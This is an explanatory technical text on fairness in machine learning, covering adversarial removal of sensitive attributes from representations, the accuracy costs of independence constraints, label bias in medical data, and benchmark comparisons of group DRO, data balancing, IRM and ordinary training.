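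Suppose that doctors at every hospital record a disease in 90% of the white patients who have it and 60% of the Black patients who have it, and that they never record it in healthy people. A model can fit these records well, and the same classifier can be optimal in every hospital and satisfy sufficiency for race. Among patients with a score of 0.3, 30% of each race have the disease on record, but about 33% of the white patients and 50% of the Black patients actually have it. Data from more hospitals that record the disease in the same way would not reveal this difference.

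## Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's representation

The fairness methods above mostly constrain a model's predictions or losses. Fair representation learning, which Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, changes the model's representation of the data instead. It aims to produce features that are useful for the task but contain no information about a person's sex or race. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough to achieve this.

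With this approach, a trusted body such as a regulator could process the data once and pass on only the cleaned features. Any classifier that a company then built on them would satisfy independence. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) consider this division of labour the method's one unique advantage. They argue that for a single classifier on tabular data, simpler methods do at least as well and are easier to interpret.

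### Two networks in competition

A common way to remove an attribute is adversarial training of the representation, which Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, proposed in an early form. An encoder turns the input $x$ into features $\Phi(x)$, and a classifier $w$ predicts the label from them. A third component, the adversary $v$, tries to predict the attribute $A$ from the same features. The objective is

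$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \max_{v}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(\Phi(X)), Y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(\Phi(X)), A)\big]$$

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder computes the features of a batch of examples. The classifier predicts their labels and the adversary predicts their attributes.
2. The classifier and the adversary each change their own parameters to lower their own loss.
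3. The encoder changes its parameters to lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's.

A gradient reversal layer lets a program update the encoder, the label predictor and the adversary in a single training step. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass, and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding the attribute relative to predicting the label.

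Edwards and Storkey reasoned that if the adversary does badly, the features contain little or no information about the attribute. This would follow if the adversary were the best possible predictor. Take any yes-or-no decision based on the features and treat it as a guess about the group, with "yes" meaning group $a$ and "no" meaning group $b$. The guess's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two groups, is

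$$\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes} \mid a) + P(\text{no} \mid b)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes} \mid a) - P(\text{yes} \mid b)\big]$$

The last bracket is the gap in approval rates, so a decision with a large gap also predicts the group well. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) derives a guarantee from this. If no attacker can predict the group from the features with a balanced accuracy above 60%, no decision based on those features can have a gap of more than 20 percentage points, and if the limit is 50%, the gap must be zero.

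### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The adversary used in training predicts the sensitive attribute less accurately than the best possible predictor, partly because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose one feature is +1 for women and −1 for men, and each update of the encoder reverses the sign. An adversary that has learned the old coding is wrong about everyone after the next update, so over time it may do no better than chance. But a new predictor trained on the finished features can identify everyone's sex without error.

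Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much demographic information remains in a network's representation after adversarial training. They trained encoders to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and an adversary to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age from the encoder's output. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half of the time. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

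| Task | Attribute | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In every case the original adversary was about 50% accurate, so the removal appeared completely successful. By the formula above, however, an attacker with 56% accuracy implies that some decision based on these features would have a gap of 12 points, and 63.1% accuracy implies a gap of 26 points. The attacker was more accurate on tweets that the encoder had not seen in training, at 59.7% for race in the sentiment task.

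Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Five adversaries at once reduced the leak in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words contribute to the leak, because a word that appears only a few times gets too few updates to lose its association with a group.

Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect leaks. If each layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, an attacker can in principle reconstruct the input from any layer, along with everything the input reveals about the attribute. They apply this to networks with one-to-one activation functions such as tanh. The weights matter too, since a layer that gives a feature a weight of exactly zero discards it. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU turns every negative number into 0, or networks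 that round the features or add random noise. It also concerns what an ideal attacker could recover, and a real one may be unable to detect a difference in the tenth decimal place.

Cerrato and colleagues tested what real attackers could recover from the representations that eight methods produced on six datasets. They looked for the sensitive attribute using automated machine learning, which searches over many types of model and their settings. After about 110,000 such searches, they concluded that methods without noise or rounding have serious trouble removing sensitive information, even when their features look fair at first.

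In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn a representation on one part of the data, train a new adversary on it, and measure the adversary's gap on data used for neither step. Their method releases the representation only if a statistical upper limit on the gap is below a threshold that the user has chosen, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The test accounts for sampling error, but the guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, which nobody can verify in practice.

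### Independent of the group, or independent given the label

Even perfect removal can mean two different things, which Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, set side by side. Full independence, the usual aim, requires the features to have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(\Phi(X) = h \mid A = a) = P(\Phi(X) = h \mid A = b)$$

Conditional independence requires this only among people with the same true label:

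$$P(\Phi(X) = h \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\Phi(X) = h \mid Y = y, A = b)$$

A prediction is a function of the features, so if the features are independent of the sensitive attribute, the prediction is too, and it satisfies the fairness criterion of independence. Similarly, if the features are independent of the attribute given the true label, the prediction satisfies separation. Neither converse holds. For example, approval rates can be equal across groups even when the features used to make the decision reveal everyone's group.

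Under the conditional form, the features may still reveal the group, and usually should. Suppose 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have a disease, and the representation contains only the correct diagnosis. An attacker who guesses "group 1" for the sick and "group 2" for the healthy is correct for 30% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, a balanced accuracy of 60%. Stopping this attacker would require making the diagnosis worse. An attacker's success is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless it exceeds what the label alone would allow.

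*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends the conditional form when prevalence differs between groups, but that form rules out sufficiency in most cases, as separation does, and can erase differences that matter within a label. For example, if most sick men arrive at hospital with severe disease and most sick women with mild disease, the features of the two groups must still have the same distribution. Some women with mild disease must therefore share their features with men who have severe disease, and a doctor can no longer tell from the features how ill a patient is.

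### The price of full independence

The cost of full independence has a simple lower limit, which Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for every possible method. Let $\pi_a$ be the prevalence of the positive label in group $a$, $s_a$ the share of the group that the model selects, and $e_a$ its error rate. The errors consist of false negatives and false positives, and both can be written as shares of the group:

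$$e_a = \text{FN}_a + \text{FP}_a, \qquad \pi_a - s_a = \text{FN}_a - \text{FP}_a$$

The second equation holds because correctly selected people count towards both $\pi_a$ and $s_a$ and cancel. It follows that $e_a \ge |\pi_a - s_a|$. In words, a model that selects too many or too few people must be wrong about at least the difference. Under independence, the selection rate is the same number $s$ in both groups, so

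$$|\pi_1 - \pi_2| \;\le\; |\pi_1 - s| + |s - \pi_2| \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in prevalence, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference.

In the example with prevalences of 30% and 10%, suppose the model selects 20% of each group and always selects the sick before the healthy.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
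| Prevalence | 30% | 10% |
| Selected | 20% | 20% |
| Sick but not selected | 10% | 0% |
| Healthy but selected | 0% | 10% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 100% |

The errors add up to 20%, which is the minimum. A better model could not lower them, because this model's ranking is already perfect. The model misses a third of the sick people in group 1 and none in group 2, but comparing only error rates would not reveal this disparity, because the two groups have the same error rate.

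Any selection rate from 10% to 30% gives the same sum of the two groups' error rates, but the split between the groups changes. At 30%, group 1 has no errors and group 2 has an error rate of 20%. If group 2 makes up only 5% of the population, the average error is then 1%, compared with 10% at a selection rate of 20%. A developer who minimises average error subject to independence would therefore place all the errors on the minority.

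If independence is only approximate, so that the selection rates may differ by $\Delta$, the two groups' error rates still add up to at least $|\pi_1 - \pi_2| - \Delta$. Zhao and Gordon also proved that if the best decision rules for the two groups are close to each other, a fair representation leads to similar error rates in both groups.

### When removal cannot be both useful and free

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies when prevalence differs. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a broader argument that covers any reason why group membership might help to predict the label. They divide an input into features that the disease causes and features that the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for instance, the first are the pixels of the lesion and the second the colour of the surrounding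 skin. They call data unbiased if the group features give no further information about the recorded label once the disease features are known. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A representation that is independent of the group can use only the disease features.
2. Ordinary training, with enough data, uses exactly those features that help to predict the label.
3. Removal is effective only if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept. By premise 2, ordinary training keeps group features only when they help, so the training data must be biased.
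4. Removal is harmless only if the representation still contains everything in the input that helps to predict the label when the model is in use. By premise 1, group features must then add nothing, so the test data must be unbiased.
5. If training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

So removing a sensitive attribute from the representation lowers accuracy on data like the training data, unless there was nothing to remove.

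The second premise is an idealisation. With few training examples, a model trained in the ordinary way may rely on group features that do not help, and removing them could then improve the model by keeping it simple. Jones and colleagues accept this but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

The third premise also has a gap. If a scan shows a disease perfectly and the disease is more common in one group, group features add nothing to the prediction, so the data count as unbiased. But an ordinary representation reveals something about a patient's group, because it encodes the disease. The conclusion still holds in this case, because Zhao and Gordon's bound shows that removing that information would cause errors.

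The experiments support the argument. Jones and colleagues compared an adversarial method with ERM on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from five collections of medical images and using sex, age, race or skin type as the attribute. When training and test data came from the same source, removing the attribute left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination.

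### Three sources of bias

The argument does not establish whether removing the attribute helps when the training data are biased but the data the model is used on are not. That depends on how the bias arose. Jones and colleagues distinguish three sources of bias. The examples in the table come from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025).

| Source | What differs between groups | Example |
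|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages, so the disease is more advanced in some of them |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one race |
| Annotation | How the label records the disease | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and is less reliable in one language |

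None of these differences is unfair in itself. Breast cancer, for example, is much rarer in men, and a model that ignored this would help no one. Jones and Glocker stress that the same dataset can fit both a causal account in which a difference is real and one in which it is an artefact, so deciding whether to remove it requires knowledge of the field as well as the data.

How easily a model can recognise the group also matters when annotations are biased. Suppose a pattern on a scan always means disease, the pattern is equally common in both groups, and annotators have missed a quarter of the cases in group 1. A model that can tell the groups apart learns to give scans with this pattern a 75% probability of disease in group 1 and 100% in group 2. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it gives all these scans 87.5%, so group 1 benefits from the correct labels in group 2.

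Jones and Glocker tested this by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. How well a network could recognise the group varied widely, with an AUC for predicting sex of 0.64 from retinal photographs and up to 0.99 from chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean test data. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

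### Wrong labels and the worst group

Minimising the worst group's risk does not protect against annotation bias, because the risk is measured against the biased labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick, and the annotators record every case in A but miss the 100 early cases in B. A model that flags exactly the sick patients has a measured error rate of 10% in B, because the early cases count as false positives. An otherwise identical model that ignores early signs of disease in B has a measured error rate of zero in both groups, so minimising the worst group's risk selects the second model.

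| | Recorded error, A | Recorded error, B | True error, A | True error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every sick patient | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores early signs in B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A perfect model would appear to fail group B when scored against the records, because the annotators overlooked some of B's patients. Group DRO would raise B's weight until the model overlooked the same patients. ERM would also push the model in this direction, but group DRO gives B's faulty labels more weight. If the validation data had the same errors, worst-group performance would then appear to improve. A rule that requires equal error rates has the same problem.

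Hiding the group could help here in principle. If A were much larger than B, a model that could not tell the groups apart would learn from A's labels that early signs mean disease. But this works only if the early signs look alike in both groups and the group information has been removed.

### Census data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared the two forms of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the difference in prevalence between groups, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them, in both the training and test data. In the Dutch census data, where the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation, this lowered the prevalence among women from 33% to 20%, compared with about 62% among men. For the X-rays, they deleted half of the positive images of women.

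Most removal methods the researchers tried on the X-rays failed. After standard adversarial training, a new attacker could still recognise a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95. Some methods seemed to work when tested against linear attackers but failed against nonlinear ones. They therefore used fair normalising flows for the main comparison. This method models each group's distribution explicitly and brings the two distributions together. On the Dutch data, it reduced the attacker's AUC from 0.77 to 0.52.

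The table shows the gap in equalised odds between groups, and the AUC for the task itself, averaged over three runs.

| | Gap, ERM | Gap, full | Gap, conditional | AUC, ERM | AUC, full | AUC, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
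| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On the Dutch data, full independence cut the gap in positive predictions from 30 percentage points to 1. But it raised the gap in equalised odds from 0.05 to 0.31, and the task AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The gap between women and men in positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, also grew from 0.27 to 0.63. The deleted examples are only part of the reason for these changes, because the equalised-odds gap under full independence was still 0.27 with the Dutch data at their natural prevalence.

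Much of the lost accuracy comes from removing the sensitive attribute from the whole representation. Aligning only the final score on the Dutch data gave an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, though the equalised-odds gap was still 0.26.

On the X-ray tasks, enforcing full independence halved the equalised-odds gap and lowered AUC by about one point. Prevalence differed by only 8 to 10 percentage points between the sexes, so the bound on errors is low. Removal was also incomplete, since attackers could still recover the attribute with an AUC above 0.6. Results on COMPAS improved slightly too. The paper's claim that removal creates new bias therefore holds for four of the seven tasks, most clearly where prevalence differs greatly.

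The conditional form did at least as well as full independence on every task, and its task AUC was never more than three points below ERM's. It reduced the gap on every dataset except the crime data, which have few positive examples in one group. The size of its benefit is uncertain, though, because a run-by-run listing in the paper's appendix gives gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data and 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, much larger than the averages in the main results.

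The gap also depends on the classification threshold. The figures in the table use a threshold chosen on validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, the gap on Adult under full independence is only 0.06, because the model then gives hardly anyone a positive prediction.

Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal prevalence and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalences. Under full independence, the gap in positive predictions grew from 2 to 19 percentage points. Under the conditional form, the equalised-odds gap stayed at 0.05 or less, consistent with the earlier result that separation holds under such shifts.

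### When removal helps

The original worry still has some basis, because networks do learn more about people than their task requires. Using the ordinary X-ray networks, an attacker could recognise sex with an AUC of 0.98. Edema affected about 31% of the men and 21% of the women in the test data, so knowing exactly who had it would allow an AUC of only 0.55. A network may never use the extra information about sex, but it could use it as a shortcut if sex predicts the label in the training data.

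Partly removing a sensitive attribute can make a model's errors more equal across groups with little loss of predictive performance. With full independence as the target and the removal penalty at about half strength, the equalised-odds gap for edema fell from 0.10 to 0.02, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.835. The results for an enlarged heart were similar. Removal at nearly full strength did worse, leaving a gap of 0.05. These measures don't capture calibration, which became less equal between the sexes. The difference in how far the average score was from the true rate rose from 1 to 6 percentage points.

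Removal can also help when a bias in the training data is absent in use. Jones and colleagues created each of their three biases artificially and tested the models on the original data. To imitate a difference in presentation, they blurred half of one group's positive images. A network can then learn to associate blur with disease, which is useless on sharp images. Here, removal improved accuracy for the affected group when the group was easy to recognise from the images. Removal helped little when the researchers instead deleted half of the group's positive cases or labelled half of them negative. Where the group was hard to recognise, removal made predictions substantially worse for both groups under all three biases, probably because the features that reveal the group were entangled with those that reveal the disease.

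These tests used biases that the researchers introduced themselves. Real biases are harder to study because a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data. As Jones and colleagues point out, a developer who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

### Ignoring an attribute and being uncorrelated with it

Much of the appeal of removal comes from confusing two properties that Parikh and colleagues separate. A model ignores an attribute if changing only that attribute of a person never changes the model's prediction for them. Its outputs are uncorrelated with the attribute if they have the same distribution in every group's population.

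A model that diagnoses a disease from a blood test alone ignores sex if sex affects the test only through the disease. If the disease is three times as common in men, the model will still flag about three times as many men as women, so its outputs will be correlated with sex.

To make those outputs uncorrelated with sex, the model would have to use sex. If the test results have the same distribution in sick men and sick women, and in healthy men and healthy women, any prediction based on them satisfies separation. When prevalence differs between the groups, only a useless prediction can satisfy both separation and independence. A useful model with equal selection rates must therefore use something that distinguishes men from women with the same diagnosis. In the example with prevalences of 30% and 10%, selecting 20% of each group meant passing over sick people in group 1 while selecting healthy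 people in group 2. No single cut-off on disease severity produces that result, so the model needs a separate cut-off for each group and information about group membership.

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found this in practice. The more strongly they forced deep networks to give equal rates of positive predictions, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the networks' internal state. They could closely reproduce the decisions of a network trained this way by combining an ordinary classifier with a second one that predicts the protected attribute. They argue that such networks treat people differently because of race or gender, which is likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States. An audit of the final features could miss this, because an encoder can use the attribute in its early layers to produce features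 that no longer reveal it.

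## Tests of worst-group methods against ordinary training

Group DRO far outperformed ERM when Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and CelebA, but its lead was much smaller when other researchers repeated the comparison. The large independent benchmarks date from 2021 to 2023 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so their exact scores are out of date. Their main findings still hold in work from 2025 and 2026.

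### Balancing the groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned every method equally, trying 50 random combinations of settings per method on each of four datasets and running each combination five times. Besides ERM and group DRO, they tested two simple ways of balancing a dataset. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Resampling, the upweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tried, draws equally often from each group. Both can also balance classes (the labels to be predicted) instead of groups, in which case they need no group labels. The paper's experiments also included Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly and then trains a second one on data in which the examples the first model got wrong appear many times.

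The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Classes, subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Classes, resampled | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups, subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
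| Groups, resampled | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The biggest change from the earlier results is in ERM's worst-group accuracy (first row), which is 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than Sagawa and colleagues found. Group DRO's lead over ERM therefore falls from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Ordinary training with better settings could achieve much of the improvement that had seemed to come from the new objective.

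Group DRO still has the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling uses very little data. On Waterbirds, it trains on 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each of the four groups. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 39 for group DRO.

MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is rare. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn what sentences mean to classify the rest. Balancing the groups would discard 96% of the pairs to fix a minor problem. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO does better because it can adjust the group weights only as much as needed.

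ERM does much worse in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), where its worst-group accuracy is close to zero in all tasks. DRO without groups sometimes does even worse, and group DRO only partly fixes the problem. These results show that ERM can fail badly under some shifts. But the paper proposes a rival method, and after the Waterbirds and CelebA reruns, a very low ERM score in such a paper is weak evidence until someone else has tuned the baseline.

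### Why throwing data away can help

In learning theory, more data is normally better, so the success of subsampling needs an explanation. Part of the explanation is that deleting an example can have a different effect from giving it less weight. On data that a straight boundary can separate, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Its boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Counting one of these examples ten times doesn't move the boundary, but deleting it can.

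In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) worked out when deleting data helps. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean −4 in a class of 10,000 examples and +4 in a class of 100. The ideal boundary is at 0. Larger samples tend to contain more extreme values: the highest of the 10,000 is on average about 3.9 above its class mean, while the lowest of the 100 is only about 2.5 below its own. The gap between the classes therefore runs from about −0.1 to 1.5. A boundary at its midpoint, near 0.7, gives the small class an error rate about 14 times as high as a boundary at 0 would. If the large class is cut to 100 examples, the two extremes are on average equally far from their class means, and the midpoint returns to about 0.

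The effect depends on the tails of the feature's distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling makes no difference if the feature is uniformly distributed, because the extremes of both samples then lie close to the same fixed limits. They proved similar results for groups within balanced classes.

The deep networks in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments behaved much as the linear theory predicts. Restricting the comparison to weakly regularised models reduced average worst-group accuracy by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for group resampling, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. Resampling with early stopping is also a form of subsampling. On CelebA, the best resampled model stopped after three epochs, having seen only about 44% of the examples in the large groups.

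### Choosing a model without group labels

Training produces a candidate model for each combination of settings and stopping point, and the developer chooses among them using validation data. Suppose one candidate is 97% accurate on average and 60% on its worst group, and another is 94% and 88%. A developer who knows which group each validation example belongs to can pick the second, but one who sees only the average will pick the first, even if both came from a method designed to protect the worst group.

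Idrissi and colleagues measured how much performance drops when models are selected by average accuracy on validation data instead of worst-group accuracy. For each method, the table compares the two criteria on the same set of candidate models.

| | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Classes, subsampled | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
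| Classes, resampled | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Groups, subsampled | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Groups, resampled | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

All the methods lose more than 10 points, but only one loses more than 20. ERM with group labels only in the validation set scores 73.5%, 8 points better than group DRO with group labels only in the training set. A developer who can label only some of the data therefore has reason to label the validation set first, which is also usually smaller. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, about an eighth as many as its training set.

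Group labels in the training set also seem to matter less in newer work. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested its main method on five tabular benchmarks. The method's average worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with true group labels and 72.6% with estimated ones, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with true labels.

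These results affect how to interpret methods that train without group labels, because most of them still used such labels to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges this for every method it compares. *ProME* (2026), which constructs its own training environments, also has group membership in its validation data. These papers therefore do not show how the methods would perform with no group labels at all.

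Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class works surprisingly well when group labels are missing, since it needs only the ordinary labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that it lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across six datasets, compared with choosing by the worst group. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by an average of 15.0 points, and by 30.9 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert.

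Worst-class accuracy works as a proxy for worst-group accuracy when the worst group belongs to a rare class. On CelebA, where 15% of people are blond, a model that does badly on blond men tends to do badly on blond people in general. But if the background matches the label in 98% of each class, a model that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 98%, even though it is 0% accurate on the small groups where the background doesn't match the label.

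### Environments absent from training

IRM and related methods are meant for new environments, so worst-group accuracy on known groups is the wrong test for them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed benchmark to test them in unseen environments. It has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared fourteen methods with 20 random settings each and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

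Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing the settings: using validation data from the training environments, holding out each training environment in turn, and using data from the test environment. A developer would not have data from the test environment, and they include the third method only for comparison. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the seven datasets.

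| | Training environments | One held out in turn | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

IRM, group DRO and V-REx all did worse than ERM on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, did slightly better than ERM. The paper says that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but CORAL led by 1.8 points under one of the ways of choosing settings. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

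On Colored MNIST, IRM again performed about as well as ERM when hyperparameters were chosen using data from the training environments. When they were chosen using data from the test environment, IRM reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

Changes unrelated to invariance made more difference than the choice of objective. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by almost four points on the five datasets of natural images and drawings. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the recipe for ordinary training further, with single components adding more than two points.

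Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution against concluding too much from a negative result. Many of the methods can match ERM by setting a penalty to zero, so a tie with ERM is easy to achieve and is weak evidence about the idea behind the method. They also doubt that their datasets are the right ones, since someone who needs to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons instead of relying on photographs alone. The test measures average accuracy on each new environment, so it does not show whether IRM would help where a strong spurious correlation reverses.

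### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues asked which failures the methods can repair. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and distinguished spurious correlations from three other kinds of shift:

- In class imbalance, one label is rare.
- In attribute imbalance, some value of an attribute is rare, whatever the label.
- In attribute generalisation, the test data contain attributes that never occur in training.

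The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on some of the datasets, with no group labels in training or validation. Group DRO and resampling therefore treat each class as a group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data.

| | Kinds of shift | ERM | Group DRO | Resampling | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, class, attribute | 69.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 |
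| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert | Class, attribute | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| All 12 datasets | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 66.2 |

The gains are large in the first three rows and close to zero in the next three, a difference that an average over all 12 datasets would hide. On Living17, two methods gain a few points, but every method still misclassifies more than two thirds of the worst group.

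DFR's result on Waterbirds helps explain it. A network trained with ERM has already learned to recognise the bird, but its last layer gives the background too much weight, and retraining that layer is enough to correct this. Such retraining can help only if the network has already learned the information it needs. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by balancing the training of either the last layer or the features beneath it. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance. It gained nothing under attribute imbalance, where balancing the features gained 1.1 points, and neither step helped with unseen attributes.

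They also found that larger and more varied pre-training datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images. This fits the explanation, because such data can supply features that a small training set does not.

On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of their positive predictions were right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that flags 60 of them and 40 healthy people has 60% accuracy on the ill, its worst group, and 60% precision. A model that flags 85 of the ill and 165 healthy people has 85% accuracy on the ill and about 82% on the healthy. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore higher, but its precision is only 34%, so about two in three of the people it flags are healthy.

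### Patient records

Medical records are a harder test because they rarely contain one dominant shortcut. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used three databases and five prediction tasks. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, and readmission within 30 days for 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. They predicted only death in hospital for the 21,139 and 30,680 intensive care patients in two public databases. The study grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

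The study compared ERM on the pooled data from all groups with training a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, selecting models by their worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives did better than ERM for any group.

The exceptions in predicting deaths at Stanford were small. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for patients under 45. DRO slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 and over but worsened predictions for younger patients. No method improved predictions of readmission, and in intensive care pooled ERM was best overall, in the worst case and for each group. The simpler alternatives usually did better than DRO.

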